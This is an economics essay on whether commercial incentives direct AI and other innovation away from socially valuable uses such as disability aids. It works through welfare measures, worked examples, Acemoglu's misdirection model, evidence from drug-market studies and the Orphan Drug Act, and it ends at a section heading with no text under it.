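# Whether commercial incentives point AI away from its highest-welfare uses

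## What a developer counts and what welfare counts

Private companies mostly decide which uses of artificial intelligence (AI) become products. A firm with a capable model can build software that writes advertisements, checks contracts or describes a street to a blind pedestrian, and it will generally choose the uses it expects to be profitable. Economists use the term "direction of innovation" for which technologies people develop, as distinct from how much they spend on developing technology overall. Economists disagree about whether profit directs innovation toward the uses that do people the most good. The dispute predates AI and has covered medicines, energy and industrial machinery.

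The question is whether, given what AI can technically do at a particular time, the pursuit of profit leads firms to apply it to uses with less social value than others they could have chosen. Social value means the total benefit of a product to everyone, whether or not the seller can charge for it. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising public spending, uses a similar idea. It counts health, wellbeing, the environment and the distribution of gains alongside financial returns, though only for UK residents. The question is limited to what AI can already do because firms can't neglect a use that nobody can yet build. For example, if no robot can safely lift a frail person out of a bath, the absence of such robots from the shops is not evidence about incentives.

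### The decision to build

Fixed cost is what a firm must spend to develop a product before it sells the first unit, however many people go on to use it. For an AI product that covers collecting data, adapting a model, testing it and, in some fields, winning a regulator's approval. Each user then adds a further cost for computing, support and any hardware. Against these the firm sets the market size, which is the revenue it can expect: the number of buyers times the price that they or their insurers will pay. With N buyers, a price p, a cost per user c and a fixed cost F, the firm builds when

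N × p ≥ F + N × c

or, in words, when expected revenue covers cost. All four figures are forecasts, so in practice a firm also marks revenue down for the chance of failure and for the years it must wait.

Need affects this rule only through the price. The most a developer can charge someone is what that person is willing to pay, which depends on income as well as need. Two people may gain equally from the same device even though one can pay ten times as much for it. The number of users also matters. Because F is the same for five thousand users or five million, a small group can go without a product even when each member would pay well above the cost of serving them.

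A firm short of engineers or chips starts with its most profitable projects, so even a profitable aid for deaf users can wait behind a much more profitable sales tool. How much this matters depends on whether another firm can raise the money and hire the people to build the aid instead.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

Willingness to pay is the measure of welfare closest to a firm's own accounts. An analyst adds up the most each person would pay for a product and treats the sum as its benefit, without having to judge what anyone ought to want. But this counts a rich person's mild preference above a poor person's urgent one whenever the rich person would pay more.

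Health economists often count years of life instead. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by a score for its quality, with 1 for perfect health and 0 for being dead. A treatment that raises someone's score from 0.6 to 0.7 for ten years yields one QALY. A disability-adjusted life year (DALY) is a year of healthy life lost to early death or impairment. The quality scores in QALYs usually come from the preferences of the local population, while DALYs use one set of disability weights drawn from surveys around the world (Turner, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*).

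By convention, a QALY has the same value whoever gains it, so the person's income doesn't affect the value. Turner and colleagues note that this convention is under debate, and that some newer methods give more value to gains for the severely ill. QALYs also leave out most benefits other than health. If an aid lets someone keep a job, that benefit counts only to the extent that it raises their quality-of-life score.

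Welfare weights correct the money measure for income. A welfare weight is how much a dollar of benefit to one person counts relative to a dollar of benefit to another, and it is usually higher for poorer people. In the UK government's formula, a group's weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, with incomes adjusted for household size. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, and a group with twice the national median gets about 0.41.

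An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a firm could build one of two products, each with a fixed cost of £30 million and a supply cost of £10 per user. The first is a meeting assistant for professionals with twice the median income, a million of whom would each pay £100. The second is a navigation aid for blind people with half the median income, 50,000 of whom would each pay £400 and gain 0.04 QALYs.

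| Measure | Meeting assistant | Navigation aid | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay, unweighted | £100m | £20m | Assistant |
| Weighted, power of 1.0 | £50m | £40m | Assistant |
| Weighted, power of 1.3 | £40.6m | £49.2m | Aid |
| Weighted, power of 1.5 | £35.4m | £56.6m | Aid |
| QALYs gained | 0 | 2,000 | Aid |

The firm builds the assistant, which brings in £100 million against costs of £40 million, and does not build the aid, which would lose £10.5 million. Judged by unweighted willingness to pay, the firm is right, because the aid costs more than its users would pay for it. Judged by health, the aid ranks first and would cost £15,250 per QALY. With weights, the ranking depends on the exponent, which represents how quickly an extra pound loses value as income rises. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* on discounting lists estimates of the exponent from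 1.0 to 1.5, and the ranking in the table reverses within that range.

Governments have not settled on an approach to weights. British officials who use them must also show the unweighted totals. In the United States, the 2023 revision of Circular A-4, the federal guide to analysing regulations, recommended weights with an exponent of 1.4. The Office of Management and Budget rescinded that revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 text, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) record in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

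More data would not fully resolve the disagreement, because part of it is about values. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, points out that economists have mostly had to guess how society wants to add up different people's welfare, and he worries that the formulas they study are often far from what people prefer. A claim that AI is going to the wrong uses is therefore incomplete unless it names a measure of welfare, and it is strongest where several measures agree.

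### Three claims and their tests

People who complain that markets neglect disabled or older users may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

One claim is that too little money goes into developing technology overall, which is called underinvestment. Research that returned much more to society than to its funders, across most fields, would support this claim. Extra spending that merely duplicated existing work would count against it. Economists broadly accept that research effort may fall short, which is a reason for general supports such as research tax credits. But underinvestment overall doesn't imply that accessibility in particular gets too small a share, since raising every research budget by a fifth would leave each use's share unchanged.

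The question about AI and profit raises the claim of misdirection, that money goes to the wrong uses. Supporting this claim requires showing that, at the margin, another million pounds would bring more social value if spent on the neglected use than on the favoured one, after allowing for technical difficulty. Evidence of what causes the gap also helps, and *Market Size in Innovation* provides some for medicines. Using changes in the American population, Acemoglu and Linn (2004) found that a 1 percent larger potential market for a category of drugs brought 4 to 6 percent more new drugs in that category. Developers therefore follow market size, but this alone doesn't show that they are wrong to, since a larger market often means more patients to help.

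*Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu 2023) notes that in the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies document that supplements work. The comparison shows that revenue can be a poor measure of benefit. It is weaker evidence that research is misdirected, because the figures are for sales, and spending on a valuable drug may be low only because the drug is cheap. Acemoglu's own case for misdirection rests on a formal model and on estimates for automation, health care and energy. The claim of misdirection would be refuted by evidence that the neglected uses are neglected because they are hard, or that extra money put into them has achieved little.

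The remaining claim, non-delivery, is that good products exist but do not reach the people who would benefit from them. Good evidence for this would be a device that works in trials and that few eligible people own, but that many more take up once someone lowers or covers the cost or helps with fitting and training. If people still don't use the device when it is free and help is available, the more likely explanation is that it suits them poorly.

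The three claims are easy to confuse because, if any of them is true, people with serious needs go without products that meet them. The problems they describe also reinforce one another. A developer who expects insurers to refuse payment forecasts a smaller market and may never start, so a failure of delivery causes a failure of direction. The remedies still differ, because better coverage does nothing for someone who needs a device nobody has invented, and a general research subsidy does little for a wheelchair user whose insurer won't pay for a chair already on sale.

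### Why accessibility and older people's transport

Aids for disabled people and transport for older people who no longer drive are the standard test cases, because what a developer counts when deciding whether to build them is likely to differ from how much they benefit users.

The need per person is high among people with impairments. Software that reads letters aloud saves a sighted person a moment, but it lets a blind person keep their correspondence private. A ride to the clinic or the shops is worth most to someone who has no other way to get there. But impairments vary, which splits a large population into small markets. Blindness, deafness, a tremor and memory loss call for different products, each with its own fixed cost, and many people have more than one impairment. This variety also makes it harder to decide what counts as fair treatment. Manski gives a medical example in which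 groups respond differently to a treatment, so treating them all at the same rate leaves their health unequal, and making their health equal requires treating them at different rates. Similarly, giving everyone the same device would leave some users far more independent than others.

Average incomes are also lower, which limits what users can pay themselves. Often somebody else pays, such as an insurer, a public programme, an employer or a relative. An insurer that agrees to pay can create a much larger market than users' own incomes would support, while one that refuses can close the market however badly people want the product. The developer therefore has reason to design for the payer's rules as well as the user's wishes.

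Many older people have given up driving, so if firms neglect their transport, the cause is more likely to be price, payment or the cost of each ride than a shortage of customers. A rare impairment is a much more direct test of the effect of having few customers.

### The case for trusting prices

Still, there is a serious presumption in favour of the market. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge that no single person has. Knowledge of what people want, what they would give up for it and what they could do with the resources around them exists only in scattered and often contradictory fragments. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users economise on it without knowing or needing to know why. He thought a central office could not do the same from statistics, because compiling them means lumping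 together cases whose differences matter.

The argument carries over to AI fairly easily. Even a well-meaning official may substitute a personal ranking of needs for the users' own, for example by funding a navigation aid for blind people who would rather have a cheaper phone or the money. Firms that misjudge what people want lose their own money and stop, while governments have often failed when they tried to pick winning technologies. On this view, the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that AI is being misdirected, and pointing to an unmet need is not enough, because every economy leaves some needs unmet.

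The presumption is weaker in two places. Prices reflect what people want only to the extent that they have money to spend on it. Someone who accepts Hayek's argument can grant this and answer that the remedy is to give poorer people income and let them choose, rather than to steer technology. Whether that answer succeeds depends partly on how well redistribution works. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) model innovation from the standpoint of workers and find that steering technology improves welfare more when the social safety net is less efficient. They also find that as labour loses economic value, the aim of steering shifts from raising productivity toward improving human well-being.

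The other weakness is that products that do not exist yet have no prices to learn from. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) applies this point to AI computing, which suppliers sell by the token, a small unit of text. The paper acknowledges that the market, without a planner, pools scattered information about what people will pay. But it argues that buyers favour uses whose value they know in advance, so routine commercial work crowds out research and exploration. It also argues that public health, education and basic science get less computing than their benefit to society would justify.

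Acemoglu takes a position between the two camps. He assumes that competing firms and scientists are best placed to experiment, and asks only whether some measurable force biases their choices, such as harm to third parties that prices don't reflect, or profit margins that differ between fields for reasons unrelated to benefit. To correct such a bias, whoever alleges misdirection has to identify the force and estimate its size, but no official needs to know which invention will succeed.

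## Why profit and welfare can rank the same projects differently

Suppose a developer can build either of two AI products. Each has a fixed cost of $60 million, and serving one more user costs nothing. Product A tidies up emails, and 10 million people each value it at $12 and pay $9. Product B is a speech aid for 50,000 people with a rare impairment, each of whom gains welfare worth $3,000 but can pay only $400.

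| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90m | $20m |
| Fixed cost | $60m | $60m |
| Profit | $30m | −$40m |
| Total welfare gain to users | $120m | $150m |
| Net social gain | $60m | $90m |
| Net gain, counting only what users can pay for B | $60m | −$40m |

The developer builds A, although B would do $30 million more good. The two products differ mainly in appropriability, the share of a product's social value that its developer can collect as revenue. The developer would collect 75 percent of A's value but 13 percent of B's.

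However, there is no case for building B if welfare means only what its users can pay. On that measure, B is worth $20 million, and building it would waste $40 million. Anyone who calls B a missed opportunity therefore has to explain the other $2,600 per user. Low income is one explanation, and using it requires welfare weights. Revenue can also be lower than value for several other reasons, even when every dollar counts the same.

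### Fixed costs and a single price

If a seller could charge each buyer what the product was worth to that buyer, revenue would equal total value, and firms would build whatever was worth more than it cost. But sellers rarely know what each buyer would pay, so most set one price or a few. At any single price, some people pay less than they would have and others go without. Revenue can then fall short of a product's fixed cost even when the product is worth more than it costs.

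The economist Michael Spence analysed this in 1976 as the problem of "product selection". In his model, whether a seller can cover its costs depends on how much it can vary the price between buyers and how many customers it loses to similar products.

Competition between similar products can also lead to too many of them. Suppose A's 10 million users already have an email tool that they value at $11 and that also sells for $9. They switch to A for the extra dollar of value, and its developer still makes $30 million. But A now adds only $10 million of value for its $60 million cost, and most of its revenue is money the older tool's seller has lost. So a crowded, popular category can keep attracting developers after it has stopped being a good use of their time.

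People with unusual needs have the opposite problem. *Preference Externalities* (Waldfogel, 1999) gives the example of someone in Fargo, North Dakota, who will find Afghan food only if enough other people there want it too. Waldfogel tested the idea on 246 American radio markets because a station costs the same to run however many people listen and tastes in radio differ sharply between groups. The number of stations aimed at Black listeners rose with the local Black population, but a larger white population didn't increase it and may have reduced it. The pattern was similar for Hispanic listeners and for different age groups.

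Waldfogel uses a fruit market to explain how one group's growth can hurt another. A seller needs ten customers to cover its fixed cost. Five people will eat only apples, and five more prefer bananas but will accept apples, so the town has an apple seller. Then five people arrive who will eat only bananas. A banana seller can now open, the five who prefer bananas switch to it, and the apple seller closes. The people who eat only apples now have no fruit to buy, although their number and tastes haven't changed. If a seller needed only one customer, both would stay open, so the harm depends on the fixed cost.

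A planner who cared equally about every listener would still run more radio stations for a larger group, since each station would serve more people, so less choice for a small group doesn't prove that the market treats it badly. Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2014), in *Fixed Costs and the Product Market Treatment of Preference Minorities*, therefore compared the actual mix of stations with the best possible mix. They estimated the stations' fixed costs and then worked out how a planner would have to weight each group's welfare to choose the existing mix. The planner would have to value white listeners two to three times as highly as Black listeners, and non-Hispanic listeners 1.5 to 2 times as highly as Hispanic ones. These ratios may not carry over to products that people buy, because advertisers rather than listeners pay for commercial radio. For any product, though, a claim of bias needs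 a comparison with the best mix that the same fixed costs would allow.

Revenue depends on both the number of buyers and how widely they differ in what they would pay. Kremer and Snyder (2015) show the effect of these differences in *Preventives versus Treatments* with an example from medicine. A disease does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. A firm can develop either a preventive or a treatment, and both work perfectly and cost nothing to make. Of 100 people, 10 are certain to catch the disease and the other 90 each have a 10 percent chance, so 19 fall ill on average.

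The firm can sell the treatment to those 19 people at $100 each and earn $1,900. It can charge $100 for the preventive, which only the 10 high-risk people will pay, or $10, which everyone will pay, and it earns $1,000 either way. Both products remove the same $1,900 of harm. If the treatment costs slightly less than $1,900 to develop and the preventive slightly more than $1,000, the firm develops the treatment, and society spends almost $900 more than it had to.

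Adding more people at lower risk to the example widens the gap. Another 900 people with a 1 percent chance of falling ill would bring in $900 more from the treatment but nothing more from the preventive, which would still earn $1,000 whichever price the firm chose. Kremer and Snyder estimate that an HIV vaccine in the United States would earn its maker 26 percent as much as a treatment, because a small part of the population carries much of the risk. The figure rises to 38 percent when they allow for the lower incomes of people at high risk. For human papillomavirus, which is far more common, a vaccine and a treatment would earn much more similar amounts.

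They also found that where risk was likely to be concentrated in this way, for example because a disease spreads through sex or in particular regions, a vaccine was up to 40 percentage points less likely to have been developed, while a drug was no less likely. This is a correlation, and some of those vaccines may be harder to make. But the result for drugs suggests that firms were not avoiding the diseases altogether.

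The bias can also run against treatment. If people learn how badly a disease affects them only after they catch it, the treatment is the product that buyers value very differently, so it becomes less profitable than prevention. The seller of a speech aid that transforms some users' lives and helps others slightly would face the same difficulty.

In related work, Kremer and Snyder show that the share of a product's value that a monopolist fails to collect sets an upper limit on the welfare that can be lost through bad pricing or the wrong choice of product. That limit is much higher for B, with 87 percent of its value uncollected, than for A.

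### Users with little money

If low income alone explains the gap between $3,000 and $400, each dollar that B's users would pay has to count as $7.50. The UK government's formula gives a weight that high only to groups with about a fifth of the median income or less. If A's users have the median income, B is worth its cost when its users have less than about 43 percent of that income, and it outranks A when they have less than about a quarter. Few groups of users in a rich country are likely to be that poor on average, so the case for a product like B will usually need something besides income weights, such as a direct measure of health.

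Weights also raise the value of giving people money. The $60 million needed to develop B could instead give each of its 50,000 users $1,200 in cash. With a weight of 7.5, that cash is worth $9,000 per user, while the aid is worth $3,000. So if income is the only problem, building B and giving it away beats handing out cash only when redistribution wastes more than two-thirds of the money, for instance through administration or taxes that discourage work.

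Korinek and Stiglitz study the same choice for workers' wages. In their framework, whether an innovation is desirable depends partly on the relative income of the workers it affects. As technological progress makes labour less valuable, the benefits of steering innovation toward workers first rise, then fall past a critical threshold, and the best policy shifts toward redistribution. This is probably because steering helps workers through their wages, which matter less once labour earns little. The model is about jobs and pay, so it applies to aids for disabled people only by analogy, but it undercuts the idea that more disruption from AI always strengthens the case for steering.

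Cash helps people choose among products already on sale, but it helps less when a product doesn't exist yet, because no single buyer can cover the fixed cost of developing it. One user with an extra $1,200 can't commission B. A developer would have to expect nearly all 50,000 users to spend the whole sum on B before building it, and many will have more pressing bills.

Differences in income between countries also affect research. Acemoglu describes work by Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry on crop varieties. Plant breeders have concentrated on resistance to pests that matter in the United States and other Western countries, while farmers elsewhere face related but different pests. Moscona and Sastry estimate that directing innovation better toward conditions in less developed economies could raise world agricultural output by about 58 percent. The farmers who lose out have different needs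 as well as less money, so income can't explain the whole gap.

### Benefits to people who don't buy

A speech aid can save time for relatives and carers as well as for its user. If the relatives and carers don't help pay for it, the developer's revenue doesn't reflect their benefit. A family could in principle pool its money, but pooling becomes impractical when a product helps millions of strangers a little.

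COVID-19 vaccines show how large the difference can be. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, and once enough people are vaccinated, schools and businesses can reopen for everyone. In *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) estimated that the capacity to make and deliver 3 billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world. That is about $5,800 per course, while manufacturers were selling courses for $6 to $40.

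The $5,800 is an average, and the first courses did the most good. Castillo and colleagues estimate that adding capacity for another billion courses a year was worth $989 per course if it came into use in April 2021 and $576 if it came into use in July. These are the relevant figures for deciding whether to expand, and even the lower one is 14 times the highest price. The estimates assume that the pandemic was costing $1 trillion a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's figure for lost output, to allow for damage to health and education. Counting only lost output halves the value of the extra courses, to at least seven times the price.

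Paying manufacturers by the course also gives them little reason to hurry. A company collects the same revenue whether it fills an order in a month or a year, and it needs a smaller factory if it takes the year. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommended that governments pay for capacity as well as doses.

Benefits to non-buyers can't explain the whole gap, because governments signed many of the deals and had reason to count the benefit to their whole populations. In a 2026 article, the Center for Global Development, a research institute, also blames imitation, hard bargaining by a few large buyers, and political pressure to keep prices down in a crisis.

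### Copying and bargaining

Once a developer has shown that a product works, rivals may copy it. If a rival can copy B cheaply, competition pushes the price toward the cost of serving one more user, which is zero in this example, and the original developer never recovers its $60 million. Users benefit from the low price, but only if someone was willing to develop B.

Even successful inventors may keep only a little of the value they create. In *Surplus Appropriation from R&D and Health Care Technology Assessment Procedures*, Philipson and Jena estimated that the innovators behind the HIV/AIDS therapies that entered the market after the late 1980s received only 5 percent of the social surplus, which is the total benefit minus the cost of supplying the drugs. Published studies of more than 200 other drugs also implied low shares.

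Low shares are a reason to expect too little research overall, which is a separate problem from misdirected research. If every developer kept 5 percent of the value of its product, firms that compared projects by revenue per dollar of fixed cost would still rank them correctly, but would fund too few of them. Money goes to the wrong uses when the share differs between uses. Patents can cause such differences because they last for a fixed term, so a product that takes longer to test has fewer years of protected sales. Acemoglu cites Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, who found that the American patent system favours treatments for late-stage cancer over early treatment and prevention.

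Bargaining can remove the developer's return even if no one copies the product. Suppose a national health service is the only possible buyer of B and thinks it worth $3,000 per user. Before development begins, the service would agree to pay $1,500 per user, which would bring the developer $75 million. But once the developer has spent its $60 million, any price above zero is better than no sale, so the service can offer $400. A developer who foresees this never starts, and the service doesn't get a product it wanted.

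Kremer and Snyder find the same problem in medicine. Purchases by insurers or governments can reduce the bias between preventives and treatments, but they don't eliminate it if the purchaser negotiates after the firm has paid for its research. To eliminate it, a large buyer has to make a binding promise in advance.

### Acemoglu's model of the direction of research

Acemoglu's model combines two of the forces that can misdirect research: differences in markups and effects on other people. In it, a fixed number of scientists can work on either of two technologies. In the health care version, one technology is preventive and the other is curative, used after a disease begins. A scientist who invents something gets a monopoly on it, although less efficient imitators limit the price. Scientists go wherever profits are higher. As a technology advances, the products made with it become cheaper,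 which lowers the reward for advancing it further. In the usual case, the market settles where scientists earn the same in both fields.

Acemoglu then considers a planner who can move scientists between fields but can't change prices. He takes the ratio of curative to preventive technology that this planner would choose and divides it by the ratio that the market produces:

optimal ratio ÷ market ratio = [(μ₂/μ₁)⁻¹ × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

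A result of 1 means the market has the right balance, and a result below 1 means it has too much curative technology.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in health care |
|---|---|---|
| μ₁, μ₂ | Markup on preventive and on curative technology: price minus the cost of one more unit, as a share of that cost | 0.46 and 1.70 |
| τ₁, τ₂ | Harm to others when each technology advances, as a share of the output that the advance adds | 0 and 0.37 |
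| σ | How easily the economy can substitute one technology for the other, measured between the workers who use them | 1.10 to 1.14 |
| δ | How much past advances in a technology make further advances in it easier, from 0 up to 1 | 0 to 0.07 |

With a markup of 0.46, a product that costs $100 to supply sells for $146, so 32 cents of every dollar of sales is profit. With a markup of 1.70, it sells for $270, and the profit is 63 cents per dollar. Scientists respond to the profit, while in this model the benefit to society depends on the whole value of sales. The market therefore favours curative technology, which has the higher markup, by a factor of two, and the markup terms come to 0.50. High markups also discourage people from using a technology, which would be a reason to want more of it, but Acemoglu shows that profit's pull on scientists is stronger.

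The terms in τ come to 0.63. Multiplying 0.50 by 0.63 gives about 0.32 before the exponent.

Acemoglu's 0.37 comes from a comparison of 71 new medical technologies. The preventive ones produced about 60 percent more QALYs per dollar than the curative ones, and he entered the curative technologies' shortfall in the formula as if it were harm to bystanders. A difference in markups would itself produce a difference in QALYs per dollar, so he treats the two as alternative measures of one problem and doesn't combine them. Using both would count part of the problem twice.

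The exponent is only slightly above 1 at his values of σ and δ, so it changes the results little. With markups alone, the ratio is 0.43 to 0.45, so the best mix would have less than half as much curative technology, relative to preventive, as the market provides. Moving to that mix would be worth 5 to 6 percent of health care consumption. With the QALY gap alone, the ratio is 0.58 to 0.59 and the welfare gain is 17 to 18 percent. The QALY gap distorts technology less than markups do, since its ratio is closer to 1, although Acemoglu describes it as the larger distortion. Its welfare loss is larger because the shortfall in health lowers welfare directly in that version.

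He asks readers to treat all of this with "ample caution", and the inputs are rough. The markups come from the accounts of listed companies, which don't separate products. He had no detailed data dividing medical innovation into preventive and curative, so he estimated σ and δ from the number of medical articles on 279 diseases in 193 countries, and from how that number changed with the harm each disease did. Most of his alternative estimates of the markup version are near 0.4, but a few are between 0.11 and 0.17.

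Another problem with the markups is that the preventive group includes basic health care providers and diagnostics companies, while the curative group includes the major drug manufacturers. Some of the difference may therefore come from comparing labour-intensive services with patented goods, rather than prevention with cure. This makes the size of the result less credible than its direction.

Acemoglu also applies the model to automation, assuming equal markups and counting the losses of workers whose jobs paid more than they could earn elsewhere. Using patent data that end in 2015, he estimates the ratio at about 0.8 and the welfare gain at about 1 percent. He suspects that AI researchers' admiration for systems that match human performance further encourages automation, but he does not try to measure this effect.

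Market size does not appear in the formula because a larger market attracts more scientists to a technology, but the planner would send more there too, so the two effects cancel. The model treats all consumers as a single household, so it does not distinguish poor users from rich ones, although Acemoglu notes that gains to disadvantaged groups could enter through τ. Research in the model comes in small pieces, so there is no large upfront expense like the $60 million that someone must spend before B has any users.

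The model therefore predicts too little research on uses with low markups. It also predicts little research on uses with low revenue, but low revenue is not by itself a sign that research is misdirected.

### Small groups with generous payers

Neither the model nor the other causes imply that firms always neglect small groups. Suppose product C also costs $60 million to develop and serves 50,000 people, each of whom gains $1,000 from it. If their insurers pay $2,000 per person, the developer makes a $40 million profit, even though users' total benefit is $10 million less than the development cost. C has as many users as B, but the insurers' high payments attract investment that would do more good elsewhere.

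Patients who pay only a fraction of a drug's price have little reason to turn it down. Kremer and Snyder cite work by Alan Garber, Charles Jones and Paul Romer, who found that partial insurance coverage can lead to overuse of drugs and to too many firms developing them.

Acemoglu's example of a high markup is Yervoy, a melanoma drug approved in 2011. Its manufacturer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, charged $120,000 for a four-dose treatment that extended life by about four months, or roughly $360,000 per year of life. Much of that price is a transfer from insurers to the company and uses up no resources, so it doesn't prove that developing Yervoy was a mistake. But the high price gives other companies a strong reason to look for similar drugs, including ones that would add little to what patients already have.

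## What drug research shows about small markets

Medicines offer the best evidence on whether companies neglect small groups and what happens when a law makes those groups more profitable to serve. Fixed costs are high, at about $800 million per marketed drug according to estimates from the early 2000s. Doctors and health agencies count patients, so researchers know roughly how many buyers a drug could have. Governments have also changed what companies can earn from some drugs but not others, sometimes abruptly, so researchers can compare the two sets of drugs before and after the change.

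### Whether more patients bring more drugs

A good new drug enlarges its own market, so simply comparing large and small drug markets would mislead. Acemoglu and Linn avoided this problem by using the American baby boom. They calculated the share of income that people of each age spent on each of 33 categories of drug and held those shares fixed, so that their measure of the potential market changed only with the number and incomes of people at each age. As the baby boomers aged between 1970 and 2000, the potential market shrank for drugs that young people use and grew for drugs that middle-aged people use. Drug research had little to do with these shifts. Acemoglu and Linn compared them with the drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each five-year period.

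Their highest estimate, 6 percent more drugs for a 1 percent larger potential market, includes generics. Without generics, the figure is a little under 4 percent. For the 442 drugs with an active ingredient new to the United States, the estimate was 3.5 percent. It rose to 5.8 percent when they used market size five years ahead, which suggests that companies plan for the demand they expect.

These figures imply that a 10 percent larger potential market attracts about 40 percent more new drugs. That effect seems implausibly large because the potential market understates how much actual use grew. In surveys of doctors, actual use of a drug category grew by about 4 percent for each 1 percent growth in its potential market, because people of a given age were also taking more of those drugs. New drugs therefore increased roughly in proportion to actual use.

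The estimates are not very precise. The 4 percent growth in use has a plausible range of about 1 to 7 percent, and the result for non-generic drugs is no longer statistically significant when antibiotics are excluded. Acemoglu and Linn also left out orphan drugs, partly because those drugs have their own subsidies. Their results come from ordinary markets that grow and shrink, so they provide little direct evidence about diseases with a few thousand patients.

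In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (2014), Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues found a much weaker response. They used sales in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted only drugs with new active ingredients. To separate the effect of sales on research from the effect of new drugs on sales, they predicted each category's revenue from population, national income and deaths from the diseases it treats. A market with 10 percent more revenue got about 2.3 percent more new drugs. On average, it took an extra $2.5 billion of revenue to bring one more drug to market.

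Part of the gap arises because the two studies used different measures of the market. Acemoglu and Linn's figure of nearly 4 percent is a response to growth in the potential market. Dividing it by the growth in actual use gives about 0.9 percent for each 1 percent increase in use, which is still about four times the 0.23 percent in the other study.

The two teams also picture competition differently. In Acemoglu and Linn's model, the best drug in a category takes the whole market until a better one replaces it. Dubois and colleagues assume that several drugs share the market, as they usually do in practice. Suppose each of N drugs costs K to develop, supplying them costs nothing, and companies keep entering until none of them makes a profit. Total revenue R then just covers the total cost of development:

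R = N × K

If K stayed the same, doubling the revenue would double the number of drugs. With a response of 0.23, doubling the revenue adds only 17 percent more drugs, so revenue per drug rises by about 70 percent. Dubois and colleagues suggest that K might rise with the market because companies use up the easy ideas, need bigger trials to show an advantage over existing drugs, and spend more on making each product better. They also think that earlier estimates may be higher because those estimates relied on data from the United States, where profit margins are larger.

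Another difference is that Acemoglu and Linn compared drug categories within the same period. Their estimate therefore shows how companies divide their research among categories, which is what matters for a claim of misdirection. When they dropped the adjustment for the period, so that growth in the whole market counted too, the response for non-generic drugs fell to 0.22. That is close to the later study's figure, but probably by coincidence, since the two studies measure the market differently.

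The estimates have very different implications for small groups of patients. If the number of new drugs is proportional to revenue, a market a tenth of the size gets a tenth as many. If the elasticity of new drugs with respect to revenue is 0.23, it gets 59 percent as many, which is far more per patient than the larger market gets. But neither estimate is reliable for the smallest markets, where companies must decide whether to develop even one drug. Dubois and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about welfare from the number of drugs, because the first effective treatment for a disease may do far more good than the fifth.

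### A test from vaccine policy

Government decisions can also change revenue. In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein studied three American policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that compensated people harmed by certain childhood vaccines and shielded manufacturers from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people, began to pay the full cost of flu vaccination. Officials wanted more people to take existing vaccines and were not trying to encourage research, so they are unlikely to have chosen these diseases because better vaccines were on the way.

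The number of new clinical trials for vaccines covered by the policies rose 2.5-fold relative to vaccines for diseases the policies didn't cover. Each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led to about 6 cents of extra yearly investment. The increase in trials began about a year after each policy, and Finkelstein found no rise in animal testing or patents. Her data on those early stages were poor, but the pattern suggests that companies mostly moved existing vaccine candidates into trials.

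All six diseases already had vaccines, so the extra trials were for improved versions. Finkelstein judged the additional research wasteful for most of the diseases, because a new vaccine would mainly take sales from one that already worked. But in one case she estimated that the gains from better vaccines were larger than those from the additional vaccinations the policy was meant to produce. Her results are good evidence that revenue attracts investment, but they also show that the investment can go into products that add little.

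### How the Orphan Drug Act works

Congress passed the Orphan Drug Act in January 1983, after a campaign by patients' groups and doctors. *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization* (Yin 2006) describes a congressional survey which had found that companies brought only 10 drugs for rare diseases to market in the previous decade. Some companies had drugs that might have helped, but they couldn't patent them, or sales probably wouldn't cover the cost of the trials.

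The Orphan Drug Act originally defined a rare disease as one for which a company could not expect American sales of a drug to cover its costs. This was the right test in principle, but proving it was difficult and expensive, and few companies responded. In 1984 Congress added a simpler rule that counts a disease as rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 Americans. Government inspectors later called this threshold arbitrary because it was based on estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis. The threshold has not changed since, although the population has grown by more than 90 million. The European Union and Japan have similar laws with their own limits.

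A company first asks the FDA to designate its drug as an orphan drug and provides evidence that the disease is rare enough. It can then claim a tax credit for part of the cost of its clinical trials. The credit was 50 percent for most of the Act's history, but Congress cut it to 25 percent in 2017. The FDA also gives some grants for trials. The company must still show that the drug is safe and effective. If the FDA approves the drug, it will not approve the same drug from another company for the same disease for seven years.

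The credit and the grants are push funding. They lower the fixed cost, and the company keeps the money even if the drug fails. Exclusivity raises revenue, but only for drugs that win approval. How much it adds depends on the patent, because the two run at the same time. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which exclusivity outlasted every patent for half of the orphan drugs approved between 1985 and 1994, but for only 18 percent of those approved between 2005 and 2014. Exclusivity matters most for old substances that nobody can patent, for which some economists also propose prizes.

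To see which drugs the credit can affect, suppose three drugs each cost $150 million to develop, including $100 million for trials, and nothing to manufacture. They differ only in the revenue the company expects.

| Expected revenue | Profit without a credit | Profit with a 50% credit | Profit with a 25% credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30m | −$120m | −$70m | −$95m |
| $110m | −$40m | $10m | −$15m |
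| $700m | $550m | $600m | $575m |

The credit changes the decision only for the second drug, and only at the old rate. The company will not develop the first drug even with the credit. It will develop the third without help, so the credit on that drug only moves money from taxpayers to the company. The value of the Act therefore depends on how many drugs are like the second one.

### What happened after 1983

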